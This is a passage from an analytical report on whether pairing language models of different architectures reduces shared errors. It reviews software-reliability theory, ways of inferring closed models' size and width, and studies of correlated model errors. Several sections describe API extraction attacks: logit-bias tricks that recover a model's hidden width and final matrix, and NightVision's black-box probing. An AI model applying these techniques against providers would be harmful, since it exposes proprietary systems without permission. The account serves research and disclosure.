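P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance takes the place of the variance. It is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and unlike a variance, it can be negative. In the table, each method fails half the time on 10% of inputs and never on the rest. Only the overlap between the two sets of hard inputs changes:

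| Share of all inputs that are hard for both methods | Covariance | Joint failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (the same inputs) | 0.0225 | 2.5% |
| 5% | 0.01 | 1.25% |
| 1% (the overlap expected by chance) | 0 | 0.25% |
| 0% | −0.0025 | 0% |

If no input is hard for both methods, the programs never fail together, which is better than independence. Bishop describes an example from an experiment with programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor. A certain function in one program always gave 1 when it was wrong, and the similar function in another program always gave 0 when it was wrong. Since one of these answers had to be right, the two functions could never both be wrong.

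Forcing teams to work differently has often made less difference than hoped. Bishop's review found that the choice of programming language had little effect on how often versions shared faults. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the anti-missile experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents in three languages, and reported 429 joint failures against 115 expected.

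Popov and colleagues give an argument for forced diversity that holds even if the same inputs are hard for both methods. Suppose one method has a 10% chance of producing an unacceptably unreliable program and the other a 30% chance, but nobody knows which is which. If a manager picks a method at random for each of two separate teams, each program has a 20% chance of being bad, and both are bad 4% of the time. If the manager uses each method once, both are bad only 3% of the time. Even if the worse program never succeeds where the better one fails, the pair is at least as good as its better member. This approach protects against choosing a bad method, but a buyer of language models can usually get much of the same protection by measuring their accuracy first.

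### Applying the model to architecture

The same equations can express what an architectural difference would have to change. Let A and B be two architectures, with θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) the shares of separately trained models of each kind that fail on question x. J_AA is the joint failure rate of two models with architecture A, J_BB that of two models with architecture B, and J_AB that of a mixed pair. Expanding the square (θ_A − θ_B)² gives

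½(J_AA + J_BB) − J_AB = ½ E[(θ_A − θ_B)²]

The left side is how much mixing architectures reduces joint failures, compared with the average of the two matched pairs. It is zero if every question is equally hard for both architectures, however different their layers are. An architectural difference can reduce joint failures only if it changes how hard some questions are.

Looking up one entry in a list of 500 phone numbers is hard for a purely recurrent model and easy for a transformer, so pairing them should help on that task. A question about a date that most web pages get wrong is probably hard for both, and a different kind of memory won't fix that. A buyer who mostly asks questions like that would gain little from the pair.

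A mixed pair can still fail together more often than two models of the better architecture. Suppose A fails half the time on 10% of questions, as before, while B fails on 60% of those questions and 20% of all others. B's failures are less concentrated than A's on the questions that are hard for A, but the mixed pair fails together on 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 3% of questions, compared with 2.5% for two models of type A.

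Estimating θ_A and θ_B takes several models of each architecture, trained separately on comparable data. A buyer who only has to choose between particular pairs can simply count how often both models in each pair fail on questions like the buyer's own. Littlewood and colleagues likewise conclude that software engineers have to measure, rather than assume, how far failures depend on each other.

### Where the comparison breaks down

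The programming teams worked from the same specification, had taken similar courses and could consult the same textbooks. Knight and Leveson had corrected the specification after an earlier experiment and saw no sign that it caused the common faults. In several other experiments that Bishop reviews, however, ambiguous or incomplete specifications were the main cause of such faults. An ambiguous question could similarly lead different language models to make the same error.

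Shared training text is a more serious problem, because it undermines the assumption that two systems fail independently on any given input. Whether a model gets a date wrong may depend on whether one misleading page was in its training text. If two developers choose their pages separately, one model may learn the error and the other may not. If both use the same collection of web pages, both models learn it or neither does. This adds another term to the equation:

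P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B) + E[c(x)]

where c(x) is the covariance between the two models' failures on question x that remains because their training was not separate. Eckhardt and Lee, like Littlewood and Miller, set it to zero. For language models it is probably positive, and larger still if one model learned from the other's outputs or started from its weights. Two models with quite different difficulty functions could therefore still share many errors.

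The numbers from the software experiments do not carry over to language models. Two programs that each fail on one input in 1,000 can fail together up to 1,000 times as often as independence predicts. Two language models that each get 20% of questions wrong can fail together at most five times as often as independence predicts, because they cannot both be wrong on more than 20% of questions and independence already predicts 4%.

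Dependence between models is much easier to measure when their error rates are high. If two models are each 80% accurate and fail independently, a test of 1,000 questions should produce about 40 joint errors, so a large excess would be detectable. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence for software that must almost never fail, because the tests would take far too long. A buyer would have the same problem with rare but serious failures, such as both models missing the same dangerous instruction once in a million requests.

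## What is known about the architecture of closed models

Most people who use a language model use a closed one, meaning that the developer keeps the weights and offers access only through an app or an API. The open models of 2026 differ in their attention, their mix of layers and the number of parameters they use per token. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly keep secret whether their leading models differ in the same ways, so a buyer who pairs Claude with Gemini can't be sure of getting two different architectures.

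### Company statements and rumours

OpenAI declined to give any details of GPT-4's architecture, including the model's size, in its 2023 technical report. Google withheld the same information about PaLM 2. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) quotes both companies' statements and notes that developers often cite competition and safety as reasons for the secrecy.

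Google has since disclosed a little more. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes the model as a sparse mixture-of-experts (MoE) transformer, as Google had already described the Gemini 2.5 family. "Sparse" here refers to the experts, not the attention. The description rules out a dense model but little else, because all the larger open models in the census are also MoE and their attention still varies widely. It also covers only the models it names. Developers often change designs between versions, so Gemini 4 may differ from Gemini 3 Pro.

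OpenAI and Anthropic have not confirmed even whether their closed models are dense or MoE. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement credits the model to research on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and an independent catalogue lists its parameter count and architecture as undisclosed. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) studied five Claude models, up to Opus 4.6, and had to allow for both dense and MoE architectures.

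Google's open models are only indirect evidence about Gemini, because their designs vary too much to show which design Gemini uses. According to vLLM, a project whose software runs open models, Google built Gemma 4 from the same research and technology as Gemini 3. But Gemma 4 includes both a 26-billion-parameter MoE model and a 31-billion-parameter dense one. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Zhang et al., 2026) also describes a 12-billion-parameter version that takes in raw audio and image patches without a separate encoder. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page also lists DiffusionGemma and RecurrentGemma, which has recurrent layers.

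Rumours circulate about details that developers don't disclose. Lao Guo's Learning Space, in *What's Inside GPT‑6's 'Spud' Release?*, reported that OpenAI had released GPT-6 on 14 April 2026 with 5 to 6 trillion parameters, a mixture of experts and a context of 2 million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* came out on 3 September 2026, and the catalogue gives the model a context of 1.05 million tokens. Neither the rumoured release date nor the context length matches these sources, and readers have no way to check the parameter count.

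### Reading a model's width from its scores

Under the right conditions, a model's outputs reveal its width, which is the length of the vector that represents each token between layers. The model's last matrix turns this vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Although the vocabulary is much larger than the width, the number of scores that can vary independently is at most the width.

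Suppose a model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens, and its last matrix turns the vector (a, b) into the scores a, b, a + b and 2a − b. Three prompts might give:

| Prompt | Hidden vector | Scores of the four tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| Second | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| Third | (5, 0) | 5, 0, 5, 10 |

An outsider sees only the last column. The third row of scores is twice the first row minus the second, and the scores for any further prompt will also be a combination of the first two rows. The number of independent rows, called the rank of the matrix, is therefore 2, the same as the width.

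The scores are z = Wh, where h has d numbers and W has d columns, so the scores from any number of prompts form a matrix of rank at most d. If a model has a width of 4,096, then after 4,096 suitable prompts, the scores from any further prompt are combinations of earlier ones, even if each prompt yields 100,000 scores. Rounding blurs this limit slightly, so researchers compute the matrix's singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, and look for a sudden drop. Carlini and colleagues found the drop at 2,047 for Pythia-1.4B, whose true width is 2,048. For GPT-2 Small, whose width is 768, they found it at 757 because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

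APIs usually return the logarithms of probabilities instead of raw scores. This makes little difference, because softmax shifts all the log-scores for a prompt by the same amount and leaves the differences between tokens unchanged:

log pᵢ − log pⱼ = zᵢ − zⱼ

In 2024, APIs showed probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but some also let users add a bonus to the scores of chosen tokens. A large enough bonus would make any token likely enough to be shown, and the user could then calculate what its probability would have been without the bonus. Researchers could reconstruct the hidden scores by repeating this for successive batches of tokens.

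*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) used this method to estimate the width of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, for less than $1,000. Carlini and colleagues independently recovered widths of 1,024 for OpenAI's older ada model and 2,048 for babbage. They also extracted the whole last matrix of both models, up to a change of coordinates, for under $20. They told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

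A width of 4,096 is not enough to determine the size of gpt-3.5-turbo. The model could have been a dense model of about the same size as Pythia-6.9B and LLaMA 7B, which have that width. It could also have been a mixture-of-experts model many times larger, because adding experts does not lengthen the vector for each token. The width also doesn't show which earlier tokens the attention covers.

### NightVision

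Most commercial APIs now show at most the log-probability of the token just produced, and they no longer let users add a bonus to a token's score. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents NightVision, a method that can estimate a model's width despite these limits. It starts with prompts that make little sense, such as strings of Braille, emoji or mathematical symbols. These have no obvious continuation, so the model spreads its probability over many tokens. NightVision sends each prompt repeatedly and records every token that appears, along with its log-probability. It then drops some prompts and keeps only the tokens that appeared under all the others. This gives a complete table of log-probabilities by prompt and token, and NightVision estimates the width from the table's rank.

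The table needs more columns than the model's width, and filling it takes many calls. For a model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 equally likely tokens, the formula from Ellis and colleagues gives about 740,000 samples for each of 5,000 prompts, or about 3.7 billion calls. In practice, they needed more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of parameters. That many tokens would cost between $2 million and $10 million at the catalogue's list prices for GPT-6 Astra, which are $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Carlini and colleagues had earlier found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $200.

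NightVision estimates depth and parameter count from the time that passes before the first token of an answer arrives. In a standard transformer with L layers and width d, the work of reading a prompt of n tokens is roughly

L(a·nd² + b·n²d)

where a and b are constants. The first term covers the multiplications by weight matrices, and the second covers the comparisons between tokens in attention. Once the width is known, the way the delay grows with the length of the prompt gives an indication of the number of layers.

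Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision on 32 open models, whose true dimensions they could look up:

| Property | Average error |
|---|---|
| Width, all 32 models | 23% |
| Width, MoE models only | 9% |
| Depth and parameter count, models of at least 3 billion parameters | about 53% |

The estimated width was exactly right for four of the models and within 10% for twelve. With an error of 53%, the estimate for a model with 400 billion parameters would be about 190 or 610 billion.

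NightVision assumes that the model is a stack of transformer blocks of equal width. For a buyer who cares about architecture, this is a bigger problem than the size of its errors, because the assumption covers much of what the buyer wants to find out. Kimi K3's linear-attention layers do not have the n² term, and a timing test would probably count GLM-5.4's looped layers twice. An outsider testing a closed model would not know that either correction was necessary.

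### Estimates from speed and price

Another approach uses only public prices and response speeds to estimate a model's size. To produce a token, a model must read all the weights it uses for that token from memory, so a larger model is slower or needs more hardware. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, December 2024) compares three generations of OpenAI models. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4, $30 for GPT-4 Turbo and $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4 Turbo produced at most about 55 tokens per second, while GPT-4o produced 100 to 150.

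Erdil modelled how quickly and cheaply rented chips could run GPT-4 and smaller versions of it, and concluded that GPT-4o was probably about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or around 200 billion parameters. Erdil estimated around 400 billion for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was slower and cost $15 per million tokens.

Erdil warns that the estimate for GPT-4o could easily be off by a factor of two. The estimate also assumes that GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, although OpenAI's technical report gave no size, and any error in that figure changes the estimate in the same proportion. Prices include a profit margin that outsiders do not know, and speed depends on the chips and on how many users' requests the company processes together. The speed of an MoE model also depends mainly on the parameters it uses per token, so it could be mistaken for a much smaller dense model.

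### Estimates from obscure facts

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts it knows. A model's skills can improve without extra parameters, but it has to store arbitrary facts. If a university could have been founded in any of about 500 years, for example, its founding year takes roughly 9 bits to store, and a model that hasn't stored it can't work it out by reasoning. Earlier experiments suggest that models store between 2 and 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty, from common knowledge to the research fields of rarely cited computer scientists.

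Among open models, accuracy A rises in an approximately straight line with the logarithm of the number of parameters N, so Li fits the line and reads it backwards:

A = α log₁₀ N + β, and therefore N = 10^((A − β)/α)

The first version of the paper, from April 2026, fitted the line to 89 open models and put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 3.2 to 29 trillion. That estimate spread quickly on social media. On the fitted line, a tenfold increase in size raised accuracy by only 14.7 percentage points, so a five-point error in a model's score would more than double its estimated size or cut it by more than half. The largest model used to fit the line had 1.6 trillion parameters, so the estimate for GPT-5.5 was also an extrapolation to six times that size.

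Two researchers reran the code and found serious flaws. Under the paper's scoring rule, wrong answers lost points and a tier's score could fall below zero, but the code replaced negative scores with zero. This helped small models most, because they guess wrongly more often. Raising their scores made the line too flat, so a high score corresponded to far too large a model. The two researchers also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, many about people who share a name with another researcher. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to 1.5 trillion parameters and widened the interval.

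| Analysis | Estimate for GPT-5.5 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First version, 89 open models | 9.7 trillion | 3.2 to 29 trillion |
| Reanalysis with both corrections | 1.5 trillion | 0.26 to 8.3 trillion |
| Li's revised version, 93 open models | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |

The two researchers took the change as evidence that the method depends too much on scoring choices, and did not present 1.5 trillion as the true size. The method's author agreed that the paper had been premature and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

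The revised version drops the penalty for wrong answers and 89 faulty questions. Its estimates are reasonably close for two open models that Li did not use to fit the line. The estimate is 313 billion parameters for MiniMax M3, which has 428 billion, and about 1 trillion for GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion. Above 1 trillion, however, the method is based on only two models of known size. Its estimates for Claude Opus without extended reasoning fall from 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. Li attributes this decline to the later models refusing to answer more often, not to shrinking. Even an accurate count would not show whether a model is dense or MoE, because both kinds follow almost the same line when Li counts all of an MoE model's parameters.

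### Estimates from memorised books

Nikolić avoids disputed facts by testing how well models remember 37 famous texts, including *Hamlet*, *Alice in Wonderland* and the US Constitution. Almost every developer's training data should contain them. The model receives a fragment of 4 to 24 words and has to supply the next word. Nikolić does this at 100 random places for each text and fragment length, then combines all the results into one number z, chosen to separate the models as much as possible. For 19 dense open models, the size in billions of parameters was approximately

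N = 41.18 × e^(0.62z)

When Nikolić left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the other 18, every prediction was within a factor of two.

The formula underestimates MoE models, so Nikolić gives them only a lower bound. This is either half the size the formula predicts or the size of the largest dense model that the MoE model clearly beats, whichever is larger. The bound was correct for all 16 open MoE models in the test, but it ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. Nikolić then applied the method to 21 closed models, some of which Li's revised version also covers:

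| Closed model | Li's estimate (90% interval) | Nikolić's lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion (0.7 to 6.9) | 111 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 trillion (0.3 to 3.4) | 111 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 trillion (0.5 to 5.1) | 433 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.8 trillion (0.2 to 2.5) | 405 billion |

The two columns are compatible, because a lower bound can be far below the true size. But the methods rank the models differently by size. Li puts GPT-4.1 above Claude Opus 4.6, while Nikolić's formula, before any allowance for error, gives 122 billion parameters for GPT-4.1 and 866 billion for Opus 4.6.

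GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all have a bound of 111 billion, but that isn't enough to support Nikolić's suggestion that OpenAI may have stopped making its models larger. Xiaomi's open MiMo-V2-Pro has the same bound and a trillion parameters.

### Choosing vendors for diversity

Outsiders can put rough limits on a closed model's size and, if the API shows probabilities and they can pay for enough calls, on its width. They have no reliable way to tell which kind of attention it uses, how many of its layers are recurrent or how it routes tokens to experts. Full attention takes disproportionately longer on long prompts, so timing might help in principle, but a vendor's caching and scheduling also affect the delay, and the indexer in DeepSeek's sparse attention still compares every pair of tokens. Behaviour is no better a guide, because the attention layers in hybrid models prevent most of the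 failures that would otherwise reveal the recurrent layers.

The properties that outsiders can estimate are not very useful for choosing models that fail differently. Models of different sizes, for example, may differ mainly because the smaller one makes additional errors. Li sorted questions by difficulty using six models of increasing size and discarded any question that a smaller model answered correctly but a larger one missed. This removed only about 15% of the questions. On the rest, the larger models correctly answered every question that a smaller one did, so a smaller model would rarely have corrected a larger one's factual error.

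A buyer who needs a known architectural difference could pair Gemini 3 Pro, which Google says is MoE, with a dense open model such as Granite 4.1. The open model would probably be weaker, and its extra errors could cancel the benefit. The buyer would also have to check that the service runs the model it advertises. Gao and colleagues, cited by Li, found that 11 of 31 services offering Llama models produced a different distribution of answers from Meta's original weights. A buyer pairing two closed models could ask the vendors to disclose the attention type and layer mix under contract, and to announce any changes.

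Without such an agreement, choosing two vendors does not guarantee two architectures, and the buyer has to rely on counting joint failures.

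## Whether different models give the same wrong answers

Buyers can count how often two closed models give the same wrong answer, even without access to their internals. Researchers have done this for hundreds of models and found that models from different companies share far more wrong answers than chance would produce. These counts are much weaker evidence about the effect of architecture, because models with the same architecture often also share training data, and sometimes weights.

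### Sixty thousand pairs of models

Kim and colleagues used two public leaderboards and one test of their own. They took 349 of the 500 most accurate models on Hugging Face's leaderboard of open models, with at most five from any individual. They also used 71 open and closed models from Stanford's HELM leaderboard, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In their own test, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. Ratings have no wrong options for models to share, so the researchers measured how far two models deviated from human ratings in the same direction.

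| | Hugging Face | HELM | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 | 20 |
| Questions or ratings per model | 12,032 | 14,042 | 1,800 |
| Average error agreement | 42.3% | 60% | correlation of about 0.65 |
| Agreement by chance | 12.7% | 33.3% | |
| Effect of same company | +0.066 | +0.022 | +0.021, not significant |
| Effect of same architecture | +0.076 | not tested | not tested |
| Effect if both models are one standard deviation more accurate | +0.050 | +0.136 | +0.086 |

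The chance rates differ because most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, while HELM's have four. Every pair of models on Hugging Face agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5% of the pairs on HELM. Two HELM models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection.

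In a job market simulated by Kim and colleagues, up to 20 firms each used a different model to rank the same applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, that share would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of the rejected applicants were probably poor fits for the job, so not all of the difference is due to shared error.

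The effects in the table come from linear regressions over all pairs. For Hugging Face, the main terms are

agreement = 0.398 + 0.066C + 0.076A + 0.014a₁ + 0.013a₂ + 0.023a₁a₂ − 0.022s

C is 1 if both models come from the same company, and A is 1 if they have the same architecture label. The accuracies of the two models, a₁ and a₂, are measured in standard deviations from the average, and s is their difference in size on a similar scale. Two models of average accuracy that share neither company nor label should agree on 39.8% of their joint errors. Sharing a label raises this to 47.4%, and sharing both label and company raises it to 54.0%. But two models that share neither should also reach about 54% if each is two standard deviations more accurate than average. High accuracy can therefore offset the reduction in agreement from choosing different companies and architectures, though more accurate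 models also have fewer errors to share.

The term a₁a₂ is also positive when both models are below average, so part of this effect comes from similar accuracy rather than high accuracy. The reported standard error of the architecture coefficient, 0.001, is probably too small, because each model appears in 348 of the 60,726 pairs. Tieman and Markou address this problem in their own data by resampling whole models instead of pairs.

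### What the architecture labels mean

The labels in the regression are names of software classes, such as LlamaForCausalLM, which tell Hugging Face's software which code to use to run a model. Counting the models in the paper's appendix by label gives:

| Label | Models | Published by the original developer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2ForCausalLM | 156 | 22 |
| LlamaForCausalLM | 108 | 5 |
| Gemma2ForCausalLM | 35 | 1 |
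| MistralForCausalLM | 20 | 2 |
| Phi3ForCausalLM | 12 | 6 |
| Eight others, or unknown | 18 | |

Most of the models published by anyone other than the original developers are fine-tunes or merges, which start from an existing model's weights. A hobbyist's fine-tune of Qwen2.5-14B has the same label as its parent and retains nearly everything the parent learned. The company variable would not capture this link, because the hobbyist and Alibaba are different publishers. Since the regression also has no separate variable for a common parent, the coefficient of 0.076 must include much of the effect of shared weights.

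The Qwen2 and Llama labels account for about 95% of all pairs with matching labels, and they describe very similar networks. Both are dense transformers, and Qwen2 differs mainly by adding a learned constant to each query, key and value. It's hard to see how such a small change could alter error agreement by several percentage points. Differences in training data and parent models are much more likely causes.

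Some labels also hide a shared origin or suggest one that doesn't exist. Four fine-tunes of Microsoft's Phi-3-medium are labeled Mistral, so the regression treats their architecture as different from Phi-3-medium's. One model from the Chinese developer InternLM appears twice, once under its own label and once in a version converted to the Llama format. The Llama label also covers models that 01.AI, DeepSeek and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained themselves. Pairs of models that share a label but were trained separately would be useful for separating the effects of design from those of weights, but the regression doesn't distinguish them from the fine-tunes.

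Only one of the 349 models, Falcon3-Mamba-7B-Instruct, uses no attention, and it appears in fewer than 0.6% of the pairs. HELM includes three versions of Jamba, the hybrid from AI21, but its regression has no architecture term because developers of closed models seldom disclose enough about their designs. The Hugging Face regression records whether each model is a mixture of experts (MoE), with coefficients of 0.001 and 0.005 that are statistically indistinguishable from zero. These coefficients describe single models, so they cannot show whether a dense model and an MoE model agree less often than two dense ones. The study is good evidence that errors are correlated, but it provides almost no evidence about the effect of the differences in attention and memory that separate the designs of 2026.

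### Similarity, capability and one Mamba model

Goel and colleagues studied 130 models with CAPA, their chance-corrected measure of similarity. Its full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option. If p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the two models' probabilities for option o, then

observed = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) p₂(o), over all options o

expected = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(n − 1)

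where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities on the correct option and n is the number of options. CAPA applies the usual chance correction to these two numbers, so it is zero when they are equal. The expected term assumes that each model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong options.

Even two identical models can have a CAPA of zero if they spread their probability over several options. Suppose a model always gives 70% to the correct option and 10% to each of three wrong ones. Its observed agreement with an exact copy of itself is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52. The expected agreement is 0.7² + 0.3²/3, which is also 0.52, so CAPA is zero. Models that put nearly all their probability on one option can score much higher, so a rise in CAPA might partly reflect greater confidence.

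Goel and colleagues divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. On both MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, more accurate models were more similar. The trend held in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro. It also appeared when the researchers used only final answers, so greater confidence doesn't fully explain it. The trend was steeper for instruction-tuned models, perhaps because developers use similar instruction data.

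They also made a small comparison of architectures, using a Mamba model and a transformer from the same Falcon3 family and outside transformers from Meta and Mistral:

| CAPA between | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral 7B | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 0.173 |
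| Falcon transformer and Mistral 7B | 0.024 | 0.158 |

Goel and colleagues conclude that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning, since the two Falcon models resemble each other despite their different designs. But the last four rows are evidence against this. In all four comparisons, the Mamba model's similarity to an outside transformer is less than half that of the Falcon transformer. A buyer who already had Llama and wanted a model that differed from it would have done better with Falcon Mamba than with the Falcon transformer.

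The Mamba model's lower CAPA scores may reflect its lower accuracy rather than its design. CAPA tends to rise with accuracy, and on the Hugging Face leaderboard the instruction-tuned Mamba model scored 34% while the Falcon transformer scored 41%. If the Mamba model was also less confident, that would lower its CAPA scores further. Goel and colleagues did not hold training data fixed, and a single Mamba family is not enough to separate these explanations.

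### Studies that credit architecture without testing it

*The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) tested five chatbots on 500 everyday calculations, such as the balance of a savings account after 18 months. The chatbots answered between 45% and 63% correctly. Their patterns of right and wrong answers were only partly correlated, with coefficients from 0.38 to 0.65, and the researchers attribute this to differences in architecture and training.

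DeepSeek V3.2 is the only one of the five models with a fully published architecture, so the study couldn't compare designs. The highest correlation between errors, 0.65, was between DeepSeek V3.2, which uses sparse attention, and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Given their accuracies, this means both failed on about 42% of the questions, compared with 26% if they had failed independently. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest correlation, and both failed on about 28% of the questions, compared with 19% if they had failed independently. The study also didn't record whether two models gave the same wrong number.

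*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) examines how models that differ more in design label political texts. On one task, the errors of different decoder models, the kind behind chatbots, overlapped by 52% on average, compared with about 13% expected if the errors were unrelated. Encoder models, which read a text in both directions at once, made different mistakes. Architecture might explain this, but so might training, because researchers normally train encoders on labelled examples of the task and only give decoders a prompt. The paper attributes the decoders' shared errors to similar data and procedures. On another task, the two highest overlaps came from one model with two different prompts.

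### Bad answer keys and tempting options

When the answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly are recorded as sharing an error. This distorts the results most for accurate models, because a larger share of their recorded errors comes from the key. Mistakes in the key alone can therefore make error agreement rise with accuracy.

The table shows the effect for two models that make independent mistakes on four-option questions, spread evenly over the wrong options:

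| True accuracy of both models | Error agreement, correct keys | With 2% bad keys | With 5% bad keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 33% | 38% | 43% |
| 80% | 33% | 46% | 55% |
| 95% | 33% | 87% | 91% |

This is a serious problem for the HELM results, where questions have four options and the best models score above 80%. Bad keys could account for a good part of the trend with accuracy there, and for some of the 60% average. They matter less for the Hugging Face results, because the models make many more real errors and have more options to choose from. With ten options and a true accuracy of 45%, bad keys on 5% of questions would raise the agreement of independent models only from 11% to 13%. At 65% accuracy, they would raise it to 21%. Bad keys could therefore explain some of the trend with accuracy on this leaderboard, but not the average agreement of 42%. CAPA has the same weakness, because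 it uses the answer key to calculate each model's accuracy.

A rough check using results from Gorbett and colleagues suggests that bad labels are not the main cause of shared errors. They compared 15 open models on sets of true and false claims. The errors in the models' text answers had a correlation of 0.28 on a curated set of simple statements with almost no labelling mistakes, and 0.24 on TruthfulQA, the noisiest of their sets. If bad labels were the main cause, the correlation should have been higher on the noisier set.

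ORCA has a related problem, because its answer keys depend on the methods and rounding rules of one website's calculators. One question is about the adult weight of a six-week-old puppy that weighs 3 kilograms. The expected answer is 57.32 pounds, from a rule of thumb that divides the puppy's weight by its age in weeks and multiplies by 52. DeepSeek's answer of 26.32 pounds was based on the assumption that a puppy of that age has about a quarter of its adult weight. Two chatbots that used the same alternative rule would both be marked wrong. Rounding and precision caused 35% of recorded errors, so models that round in similar ways would also seem to fail together.

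Tempting wrong options, by contrast, cause real errors. If one wrong option on a ten-option question attracted about 64% of errors, two models that erred independently would give the same wrong answer 42% of the time. Tempting options could therefore produce the whole Hugging Face average even if the models were not otherwise alike. A buyer who uses one model to check another would still miss the shared errors. But tempting options matter for explaining why models share them, because the same option may mislead models of any design.

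Tempting wrong options could also contribute to the tendency of more accurate models to share more errors. Strong models get the easy questions right, so more of their errors fall on questions with an especially plausible wrong option. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for this. Goel and colleagues sorted questions by how many models answered them correctly and found that similarity was about the same at every level of difficulty, with a slight rise for the hardest. This is evidence against difficulty as the main explanation, but not necessarily against tempting options, since a hard question may not have one. Tieman and Markou's baseline corrects for tempting options, but they control for accuracy and do not test the trend.

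A preference for certain answer letters can also create patterns in models' errors on multiple-choice questions. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) rotated the order of the options and found that this preference was the strongest pattern in the errors of 24 models, apart from overall skill. The pattern depended mainly on one weak model, Llama-3.2-1B. When a question counted as correct only if a model got it right in every rotation, the remaining pattern was barely significant and came from that model and two pairs of near-duplicate models. A study that includes weak or closely related models can therefore find patterns in errors that have nothing to do with how most models work.

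### Results from newer models

Most of the models in the two large studies date from 2024 or earlier. More recent work confirms that errors are correlated across companies but doesn't clarify the cause. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges that pick the better of two answers, so there is only one wrong choice and no wrong option can be more tempting than another. On RewardBench, a test of such judgements, errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between different versions of Gemini, but only 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one.

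Label errors alone could produce much of this pattern, so it doesn't by itself show that an open-weight judge makes a good partner for a closed one. If 5% of the labels were wrong and two judges independently misjudged 6% of the pairs, each would score about 90%, and their recorded errors would have a correlation of 0.39. The correlation between one of these judges and a weaker one that misjudged 30% would be only 0.12. On a second test, about the safety of answers, the leading models were hardly more accurate than the open-weight ones, but the judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still had much more similar errors than the open-weight judges did. This suggests that accuracy alone doesn't explain the similarity.

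Forecasting questions can be asked without answer options, and events eventually settle them, which avoids most disputes over the correct answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found error correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. Removing questions whose outcomes might have appeared in training data barely changed the average. For human forecasters, the paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable, because when an event with a 10% chance happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. But this applies to people too, so it does not explain why the models' errors are so much more correlated than people's.

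Gorbett and colleagues tested whether pairing models from different families reduces shared errors. They trained simple classifiers to detect whether each model treated a claim as true, using its internal activations rather than its written answers. With one type of classifier, the correlation between errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Neither type showed a clear difference in correlation when the researchers compared only models of similar size. The family label, like Kim and colleagues' labels, combines differences in design, data and developer, and even together these differences removed very few joint errors.

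### Open-ended answers

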